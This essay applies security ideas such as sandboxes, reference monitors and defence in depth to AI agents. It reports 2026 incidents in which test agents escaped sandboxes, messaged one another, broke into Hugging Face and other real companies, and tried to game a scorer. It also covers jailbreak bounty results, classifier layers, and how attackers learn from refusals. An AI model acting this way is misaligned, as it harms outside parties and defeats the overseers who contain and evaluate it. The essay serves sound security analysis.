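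BGP is also their analogy for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. During one hacking test, the target computer failed to start, so OpenAI's o1-preview found the software that controlled the test and used it to start the target and get the answer. The comparison is loose. Cryptographic signatures can stop false BGP routes because each address has a known owner, but there is often no complete record of what a developer meant by a task.

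Their comparison with malicious software is a closer match. Some malware behaves well when it detects that an analyst is running it on a test machine. A model that could recognise a test might do the same, and good test results would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

The last lesson Williams-King and colleagues draw is that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods. They contrast ordinary software, which they say has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, with a 400,000-line NASA program that had 0.01 per thousand and cost about $30 million a year. The seL4 kernel is a better example of proof, because NASA's record owed a great deal to slow and careful working methods. The seL4 team could write down everything the kernel was allowed to do. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that for an advanced AI model, the theorems people most need would involve human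 intentions, which are difficult to formalise. They suggest that simple software might instead check a model's proof that a particular action is harmless, or that a system might estimate the probability of harm and act cautiously, but either approach would still need a definition of harm.

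## What does a sandbox guarantee, and does it hold for AI agents?

A sandbox is an environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact. It works from a list of permissions, so nobody has to define harm. The imaginary picture viewer only has to read the picture its user opened and draw on the screen, so suppose the operating system allows it nothing else. An attacker who sends a damaged picture can still take over the viewer, but the viewer can't read any other file, such as the user's letters or passwords. The limit holds even if nobody has noticed the missing comparison in the viewer's code.

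The same limit applies whatever the flaw is, because the operating system checks what the viewer tries to do. But the sandbox doesn't stop a hijacked viewer from misusing the permissions it has. The viewer is still allowed to draw on the screen, so it could show the user a forged bank statement.

### Permissions, monitors and leaks

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described the underlying principle, *least privilege*, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also advised designers to start from no access and add permissions one at a time. If someone forgets a permission, the program stops working and a user complains, but a forgotten prohibition can go unnoticed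 for years.

Some part of the system has to enforce the permissions. James Anderson's 1972 planning study for the US Air Force called this part the *reference monitor*. It compares every attempt to use a file, device or connection with the list of what the program may do. Anderson set three requirements:

- No program can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor checks every access, so there is no way round it.
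- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The seL4 kernel meets the last requirement so well that its builders could prove it correct, but most systems in everyday use fall far short of that requirement.

Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) addresses the harder problem of letting a program work on secret data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. A service that calculates a customer's tax, for example, could save her income in a file that the service's owner can read, or hide the figure in the bill. It could also make the computer alternately busy and idle, so that another program reads the pattern as ones and zeros. Lampson called this kind of route a *covert channel*, because nobody built it for communication. Forbidding a program to call any other program would confine it, but he considered that rule impractical, since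 most useful programs depend on others.

### Processes, virtual machines and browsers

A *process* is a running program with its own area of memory. The processor blocks its access to other processes' memory, and the program has to go through the kernel for anything else, such as a file or a network connection. Relying on this separation means trusting the processor and the whole kernel, which in Linux or Windows runs to millions of lines of code. An ordinary process also usually gets all the permissions of the user who started it, and Cohen's virus needed no others.

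A *virtual machine* is a software imitation of a complete computer, with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor divides the real computer's memory and processor time among several virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the operating system inside one of them still has to get past the hypervisor, which can be much smaller than a full kernel. Cloud companies therefore use virtual machines to run strangers' programs side by side. They have to trust the hypervisor, the hardware, and the code that imitates disks and network cards, and researchers have found flaws in all three. A hypervisor also doesn't block a network connection that the operator has deliberately left open.

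Web browsers run strangers' code, so their makers built sandboxes into them. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, reads and draws web pages in processes with very few permissions, and a separate, more privileged part handles files and the network. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) reports that about two thirds of the recent vulnerabilities it examined in other browsers were in the kind of code that this design confines. An attacker who exploits such a vulnerability in Chrome usually needs a second one to reach the user's files. The design's own developers made this count, and attackers had not yet adapted to the design.

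### Spectre and site isolation

All these sandboxes depend on the processor. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a hardware vulnerability. A fast processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and running them before it has finished a check, such as whether a requested item is in a list. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results. Software designers had assumed that discarded instructions leave no trace, but they can change which data sit in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can detect that change by timing its own operations, and so infer data it has no permission to read.

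When Spectre was disclosed, Chrome often ran pages from several websites in one process and relied on checks within the browser to keep them apart. A page from one site might have been able to use Spectre to read a bank's page in the same process. Browser makers first made the clocks available to web pages less precise, which slowed such attacks but did not rule them out. *Spectre Is Here to Stay* (2019), a paper by engineers at Google, later concluded that software could not reliably keep secrets within a single process.

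The lasting response was *site isolation*, which gives each website its own process. A hostile page cannot easily read the bank's data if they are in a different process. Google turned site isolation on for nearly all desktop Chrome users in mid-2018 and estimated that it increased memory use by 10 to 13 per cent. Firefox followed in 2021. Google could move within months only because its engineers had already spent years working on site isolation for other reasons. It still depends on the processor to keep processes separate, but that is a more modest assumption than the one Spectre broke.

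### The permissions of an e-mail assistant

An AI agent that handles a user's e-mail can misread an honest request or follow an instruction hidden in a message. Its developer can list what the agent is able to do, though not every way it might make these mistakes. The mail server gives the agent a digital key that permits only certain operations, so the server acts as the reference monitor. The table applies if the server enforces these limits correctly and the agent's answers cannot load anything from the internet when displayed.

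| What the agent may do | Worst outcome |
|---|---|
| Read messages that the user pastes in | The user acts on a false summary |
| Read the whole mailbox | The agent also leaves out any message it likes, such as notice of a court date |
| Read the mailbox and save drafts | The user sends a draft without noticing the confidential passage in it |
| Read the mailbox and send to saved contacts | Her colleagues receive one another's secrets, or a fraudulent request for payment from her address |
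| Read, send to anyone and delete | A stranger receives her whole mailbox and uses password-reset messages to take over her other accounts, while the agent deletes the warnings |

Every added permission also makes the agent more useful. With the fewest permissions, the user does nearly all the work herself, and with the most, she could leave it to the agent. Cohen faced the same tradeoff between security and usefulness when he considered isolating groups of users to stop viruses. Designs that separate data from instructions, such as CaMeL, can ease the tradeoff by restricting which data may influence which action.

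Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. This is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent than to a picture viewer, which has only one job. A user may ask her assistant to summarise a newsletter in the morning and cancel a hotel booking in the afternoon. The developer can ask her to approve permissions for each task, but she may start approving everything. The developer can instead grant in advance every permission any task might need, which is convenient but largely gives up the principle.

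### What an ordinary sandbox takes for granted

Few sandboxes come with a proof that they work. People rely on the rest because they have worked well enough in practice, under conditions that are rarely stated.

*Limited effort goes into escaping the sandbox.* An ordinary program does what its programmer wrote. Malicious software may include an exploit for the sandbox, but a person first had to find the vulnerability, which takes skill and time.

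*The sandbox has few connections to the outside.* Each connection needs its own rules, and any service at the other end may pass on what it receives.

*The boundary has few unknown flaws.* Users can live with some, provided that attackers find them slowly and makers patch them.

AI agents make all of these conditions harder to meet. An agent can write a new program in response to what it has just discovered, and its developer may run thousands of copies at once. Suppose a boundary has a flaw that each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding, independently of the others. A hundred runs would find it about 1 per cent of the time. For 10,000 runs the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and for 50,000 runs it is over 99 per cent. Extra runs add to this risk only if the boundary still has an unknown flaw within the agent's reach. An agent also needs connections to tools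 and other people's systems, because most of its usefulness depends on them.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran without the safeguards that protect its products. Their sandboxes were supposed to prevent them from accessing the internet or communicating with agents on different tasks. However, they could install software packages through a shared internal service that had internet access.

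Agents had already misused the service during training in May and June, leaving messages there for one another and, in some cases, reaching the internet. One team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May, but the people who responded when the service broke down in early July did not understand what those signs meant. They rebuilt the service and resumed the tests. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again, using previously unknown vulnerabilities.

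Starting on 11 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI found out after a security alert on 19 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

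OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

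The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI emphasises their search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

All the ordinary conditions failed at once. The package service connected the sandbox to the outside and gave agents a shared place to store messages, one of the leaks that Lampson described. Because the sandbox depended on the service to keep agents off the internet, the service had in effect become part of the reference monitor. It was a complex product from another company, far too large to analyse completely, and it contained vulnerabilities that nobody responsible for the tests knew about. The agents also persisted far beyond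 what the sandbox's designers had allowed for. When one found something useful, it could tell the others, so their attempts lacked the independence assumed in the calculation above.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes six runs in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models reached those systems without breaking out of the test environment, which was connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built it, had misunderstood each other. The models' prompt incorrectly stated that the environment had no internet connection.

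Each test asked a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

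The condition that failed here was the limit on outside connections, which nobody had checked. A sentence in a prompt about having no internet access is not a permission rule, because no part of the system enforces it. The result also went unnoticed for a long time. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic because the earliest of the three incidents, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic has since found another incident, from January, which it missed until August.

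Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew that reading in a later assessment, which found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The findings about the models' behaviour and about isolation can both be right, since a sandbox is meant to contain a program that behaves badly.

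### Ordinary lapses or a weaker promise?

Several security specialists regard the OpenAI incident as a lapse with a known remedy. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos recommends running such tests completely cut off from the internet, and Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET calls OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy". The blogger Alderson thinks any competent security reviewer would have rejected the sandbox's design. He also points to an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, when staff investigated, correctly traced the activity to the agents, and let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

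Others expect such escapes to continue however careful developers are. According to the blog thezvi, a developer whose model finds several surprising ways out of a sandbox should expect smarter models to find many more, even after closing the known ones. Schneier, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, also calls the incident a major security failure, but adds that people can never specify their goals completely. A capable model whose prompt forbids stealing the answers may find another route that nobody wanted.

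Anthropic's incidents fit the first view almost perfectly, because a working block on internet traffic would have stopped all four. OpenAI's incident fits it only partly. The company chose to connect the package service to the internet and did not act on the warnings, but the agents also had to find vulnerabilities that OpenAI didn't know about. If OpenAI had copied the necessary packages onto the service and then disconnected it from the internet, the agents might still have broken into it and exchanged messages there, but they would not have reached Hugging Face. Like site isolation, this remedy limits what an attacker can reach, so it does not depend on finding every flaw first.

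Cutting an agent off from the outside world works for tests because a test can use imitation targets. An e-mail assistant needs outside connections to do its job, and each one goes through software that a capable agent can probe for flaws, perhaps with many copies running at once. The old assumption that a few unknown flaws will stay undiscovered for a long time is therefore much less safe for a product that gives such an agent broad access. A sandbox can still limit the damage to what the permissions allow, but only if its boundary is simple enough to check thoroughly.

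A model's tendencies affect how hard it tests that boundary. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. Anthropic questions how far these rates apply outside a simulation. Even if they do apply, 30 per cent is far too high to run the newer models without a boundary.

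### What the companies have changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices, which it also applies to its own tests:

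- Cybersecurity tests run without internet access by default. The only outside connection leads to the model, which runs on other computers.
- The testers verify this configuration before every test.
- Before the test begins, the model itself tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The testers confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look for other routes when it has none.
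- The prompt states what is out of bounds as an instruction, such as not to access the internet, instead of claiming that there is no access.

Alderson complained that he had not seen either company promise to run such tests only on computers without internet access. Anthropic's default comes close, but it allows exceptions for tests that need a connection. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. A search of recent internal tests found several more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

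OpenAI paused some of its training and is building more isolated sandboxes. Its new network controls are meant to ensure that a break-in to one service is not enough to give an agent internet access. It has also extended its monitoring. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false, and if they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity.

Almost all of this comes from the companies themselves. Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to assess OpenAI's repairs. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

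In September, soon after OpenAI made these changes, an agent in a training run reached the internet through another misconfiguration. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the agent nevertheless ran for two and a half hours. If OpenAI counted the alert among its most severe, its staff missed the new deadline by a wide margin. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient and that OpenAI was working on its test security again. OpenAI noticed this escape far sooner than the one in July,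 but the sandbox still failed to prevent it.

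## How much safety do layers of defence add?

A sandbox with an unknown gap can still be part of a safe system if something else stops an attacker who finds the gap. *Defence in depth* means using several safeguards so that no single failure is enough to cause harm. How much safety this adds depends on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons and how many times an attacker can try.

### One attack on an office

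Suppose a criminal wants to encrypt an accounting firm's files and demand money for the key. He e-mails the staff a damaged picture that exploits the flaw in the imaginary picture viewer.

The firm's mail filter discards attachments that match known attacks, and most of its computers have the patched viewer. Both measures are meant to *prevent* the attack, but this picture matches no known attack, and the receptionist's computer missed the update. She opens the picture, and the criminal's program starts encrypting her files. A monitoring program *detects* that hundreds of files are changing within a minute and alerts the administrator, who unplugs the computer. The network's rules *limit* the damage by blocking her computer from connecting to the payroll server. The administrator then *repairs* the damage by wiping the computer and restoring the files from last night's backup. The firm loses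 a day of one person's work.

A backup helps whether the files were lost to a criminal, a broken disk or a clumsy employee, so nobody has to predict the cause. But a criminal who obtains an administrator's password can delete every backup he can reach, so careful firms keep a copy disconnected from the network and practise restoring it. A backup also cannot undo theft, because a criminal who copied clients' tax records before encrypting them still has the copies.

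### When layers fail together

If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks and fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent.

Now add a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail for the same reason. The criminal might have the administrator's password, for example, and use it to switch off the filter, the monitoring program and the network rules. Suppose this happens in 2 per cent of attacks, and that the layers fail independently in the other 98 per cent. The share of attacks that get through is then

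0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 2.1 per cent. The common cause accounts for 95 per cent of that. A fourth layer that also misses 10 per cent of attacks and depends on the same password would only bring the total down to 2.01 per cent. Halving the common cause would bring it down to 1.1 per cent.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. Each of the three would miss 11.8 per cent of attacks, and someone who multiplied the three miss rates would expect 0.16 per cent of attacks to get through all the layers, about a thirteenth of the true share.

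Retries weaken layered defences, just as extra runs do when agents probe a sandbox. Suppose an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of three layers, and the layers fail independently. He has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past all three in a single attempt, so he needs about 1,000 independent attempts on average. He needs far fewer if he can learn from his failures. If every refusal shows him which layer stopped him, and he can keep what worked against one layer while he works on the next, he needs about ten attempts per layer, or 30 in total.

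A defender can make this harder by giving the same message for every refusal and closing accounts that trigger too many refusals. If an account allows 20 attempts and the attacker learns nothing from them, each account gives him about a 2 per cent chance of success, so he will need about 50 accounts on average.

### Does variety help?

In the early 2000s many security specialists worried about one common cause of failure, Microsoft Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The report distinguished redundancy from diversity. A second copy of a database protects against a random fault, such as a broken disk, but not against an attack that works on both copies. Worms such as Nimda spread quickly because nearly all the computers they reached had the same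 vulnerabilities. The report urged governments to reduce their countries' dependence on a single operating system. The trade association that published it had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, although it said Geer and his co-authors had reached their conclusions independently.

The main objection to diversity was cost. Aucsmith, debating Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), compared businesses to airlines. He argued that an airline could fly many types of aircraft in case a design defect grounded one of them, but that a standard fleet is cheaper to buy, operate and maintain. Most businesses seem to have agreed. According to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, they were still betting in 2006 that diversity would cost more than it was worth.

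Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later found flaws in its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system still differed in their firewalls, antivirus programs and patches. He also thought one system configured by experts was much safer than two configured by people who knew less about each. If an attacker needs only one way into a network, a second operating system gives them another to try.

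This last objection does not apply to layers placed one behind another, because an attacker has to get past all of them. It therefore helps if the layers have different weaknesses.

Computers can also be made to differ automatically. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop about the US Air Force's plan to put almost identical software on its new desktop computers. The workshop supported the plan because experts can check a single configuration thoroughly and participants believed that configuration mistakes gave attackers their easiest openings. To protect against flaws in the shared software, it recommended programs that arrange their memory differently on each computer. An exploit written for one arrangement will then usually crash the program instead of taking it over. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman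 and Schneider, 2009) concluded that uniform software combined with automatic variety was a sensible defence. However, the variety only works with some probability, and a crash may be almost as bad as a break-in on a computer that has to keep running.

### The CrowdStrike outage

A layer of defence can itself cause a failure. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reports that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of the total. According to TechTarget, the crashes halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

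Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel and starts early to catch malicious software that starts before ordinary programs do. An error there can stop the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update contained new rules for recognising attacks. Their definition allowed for 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. One new rule needed the 21st, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. Like the picture viewer, the program lacked a check that compared two sizes.

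CrowdStrike had tested the feature during development and stress-tested it, and a separate validator had checked the new rules, but none of this exposed the mismatch. The rules in the earlier tests, and the first ones that customers received, had a wildcard in the 21st place. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never had to look for a value there. The validator was designed on the assumption that all 21 inputs would be present. The tests therefore had a common cause of failure, and passing several of them gave little more assurance than passing one.

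CrowdStrike has since added the missing checks and now releases such updates in stages, first to a few computers and then to more if nothing goes wrong. A staged release limits the damage from a bad update whatever is wrong with it.

Variety in operating systems did limit the outage. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected, so an organisation that used them alongside Windows could keep part of its work going. Recovery was slow because many computers crashed again whenever they started, and administrators had to repair them by hand. By 29 July, ten days after the outage began, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows computers running Falcon were online.

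### The layers around a hosted AI model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can combine several safeguards. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *Classifiers* filter the user's request (input classifiers) or the model's answer (output classifiers). *Account monitoring* looks for patterns across a customer's requests, and staff can close the account of a customer who seems to be searching for a jailbreak. All these safeguards depend on the developer's control of the servers, and someone who runs published weights can leave them out.

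With *staged access*, a developer gives a powerful model to a few users first, and may never release it widely. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to only a few organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI later restricted similar technology in the same way, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*.

### Constitutional Classifiers

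Anthropic has published detailed measurements of its classifiers, which concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It permits explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example conversations for each category, and software translates and rewords them. The researchers then train two more language models on the examples. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer token by token as it appears and can stop it partway.

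To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works on most of the harmful questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One had seemed to succeed, but only because an error in the software around the classifiers let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

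The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues then built a version to block information about chemical weapons, which increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreaks unlike those in its training, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. The human attackers spent their thousands of hours on the prototype, so their results do not apply directly to the later version.

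*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors, which judge the request and the answer together, since an answer can look harmless without the request. The latest design also saves computing by working in two stages. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model calculates anyway, checks every conversation. It sends about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a separate language model, and the system combines the two scores to make its decision.

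The table compares four designs. An attack counts as a serious hole if it obtained at least half the detail an unprotected model would give on more than five of eight weapons questions. Costs are relative to the first design.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious holes found by attackers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
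| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a costlier one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The latest design saves a lot of computing. The improvement in safety is less certain, because the attackers found so few holes. If the latest design were only as strong as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would produce one hole or none about half the time. Even if it were no better than the oldest, that would happen about 12 per cent of the time. The comparison is also less certain because the questions and rewards changed between some rounds.

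Cunningham and colleagues compare the latest refusal rate, 0.05 per cent, with the 0.38 per cent in the earlier paper. Most of that improvement came before the latest changes, since their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent. Some of the refusals in each figure were presumably justified.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found some for the third design in the table, using considerable effort and automated tools. The latest design withstood about 1,736 hours of attacks in the programme, but this is weaker evidence that it has no universal jailbreaks because the programme missed those in its predecessor.

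### Do layers made of language models fail independently?

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed by replaying a sample of their attackers' prompts. About 16 per cent succeeded against a model with no safety training. Refusal training reduced this to 14 per cent, an input classifier to 2 per cent, and an output classifier to 0.5 per cent.

These figures don't show whether the two classifiers fail independently, because the comparison does not include the output classifier on its own. The output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that got past the input classifier. If it also misses a quarter of the attacks that the input classifier caught, the failures are independent. If it misses only 5 per cent of those, attacks that get past one classifier are much more likely to get past the other.

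The two classifiers are likely to share some failures because both are language models from the same developer, trained on examples from the same constitution. If the constitution omits a dangerous substance, both may miss it. The leading developers also build their safeguards with the same basic techniques, according to The Spokesman-Review, which reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems with a single approach.

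The most direct evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran a probe and two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks and compared the scores. The two classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a classifier's. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. This is what one would expect if a layer that examines the model's internal calculations makes different mistakes from one that reads the text.

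Less agreement does not mean independence, however. The probe learned from labels produced by another of Anthropic's classifiers, so it may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes. The attacks were also a fixed set, not designed to beat the combination. Published defences failed against adaptive attackers in the study by Nasr and colleagues, which is a reason to be careful with such results.

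A developer can make layers of defence more independent of each other by including some that do not interpret language. A sandbox or a limit on the number of requests works the same way however an attacker words a message. But neither can stop an answer that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for making a weapon.

### Hours of expert effort

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the safeguards of leading models since 2023 and published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025). But the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the testers could still get past every system's safeguards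 in some way, and that protection varied between companies.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. That spring its team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The figure covers one model and one kind of misuse, so it does not show whether safeguards in general had improved since December.

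Less skilled attackers can partly compensate by trying more often. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes an evaluation of 22 models in which 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a rate of about 3.4 per cent. At that rate, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The real chances differ greatly between models and attackers, but a low average success rate offers little protection when attackers can easily try many times.

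*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports what FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, spent searching for universal jailbreaks in four leading models. It combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending about $14,200. These were basic attacks, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum. The gap matters because an attacker can choose among companies. As with Schneier's network of mixed computers, the safeguards on the strongest model do little to stop someone who can get the same dangerous help from the weakest.

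### Raising the cost or limiting the chance

Hours and dollars measure what an attacker has to spend. Testers rate burglar-resistant safes similarly, by how many minutes they withstand common tools. The rating is useful because a guard or the police may arrive before the burglar finishes. Six hours of protection around an AI model is likewise worth much more if account monitoring can interrupt the attacker in the fifth hour. Without monitoring, he can keep going until he succeeds. He can also share what he finds, and the next person may need only minutes.

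A bound is a stronger claim, that the chance of failure is no higher than some figure. Testing can establish a bound only for attacks like those tested. If 1,000 attacks put together at random from a known set of techniques all fail, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of attacks made in the same way would succeed. We can infer almost nothing from this result about an attack by someone who has studied the model for a month, because that attack does not come from the same set.

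Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to connect their results to real harm. They assume that someone attempting a complex process needs help with many steps and has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each. For ten steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. They present this as an illustration and say that it assumes the steps are independent. In practice, a method that works for one step may well work for the next, and the attacker can try again where it fails.

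The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted a scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Such scores can help a developer decide which jailbreak to deal with first, but they don't measure how likely it is that a worse one remains undiscovered.

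## Did these methods make computing acceptably safe?

Billions of people bank, work and talk to one another on computers that contain unknown flaws. Whether that makes computing acceptably safe depends on the standard used. Even if it does, disclosure, patching and the other methods may not be the only reasons.

### What "acceptable" can mean

One test is whether computing's benefits exceed its losses. *When does Targeting make sense for an attacker?* (2013), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, observes that the internet's users, then about two billion, appear to gain more from it than they lose. Herley does not measure the benefits, and nobody has a reliable total for them. Even if the total benefits do exceed the losses, some people can still lose more than they gain, since the time others save by shopping online does not compensate a pensioner who sends her savings to a fraudster.

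British workplace law uses a stricter test. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A technology can do far more good than harm and still fail this test because somebody left out a cheap precaution.

Continued use is the easiest test for computing to pass, but it doesn't show that people find the risk acceptable. People know that computers are risky and keep using them, but someone who dislikes the risk may stay because her bank, employer and friends are all online. Ross Anderson (2001), a computer scientist at Cambridge, explained in *Why Information Security is Hard* that computing products become more valuable as more people adopt them and that switching away is often costly.

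### What cybercrime costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records just over a million complaints of internet crime, with reported losses of $20.9 billion, up 26 per cent from 2024. Since 2020, reported losses have grown about fivefold, but complaints by only about a quarter.

Fraud accounts for 85 per cent of these losses, and the largest part of it is false investments, often in cryptocurrency. About 2.5 per cent comes from what the FBI calls "cyber threats": data breaches, malicious software, networks of hijacked computers, stolen phone numbers and *ransomware*, which blocks access to a computer until the victim pays. Patches and sandboxes mostly protect against these technical crimes and do little to stop an investor from sending money to a fake trading platform.

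The technical share is certainly an underestimate. The FBI's ransomware total is $32 million from about 3,600 complaints, or less than $9,000 each. That total usually leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and repair costs, and some victims report no amount.

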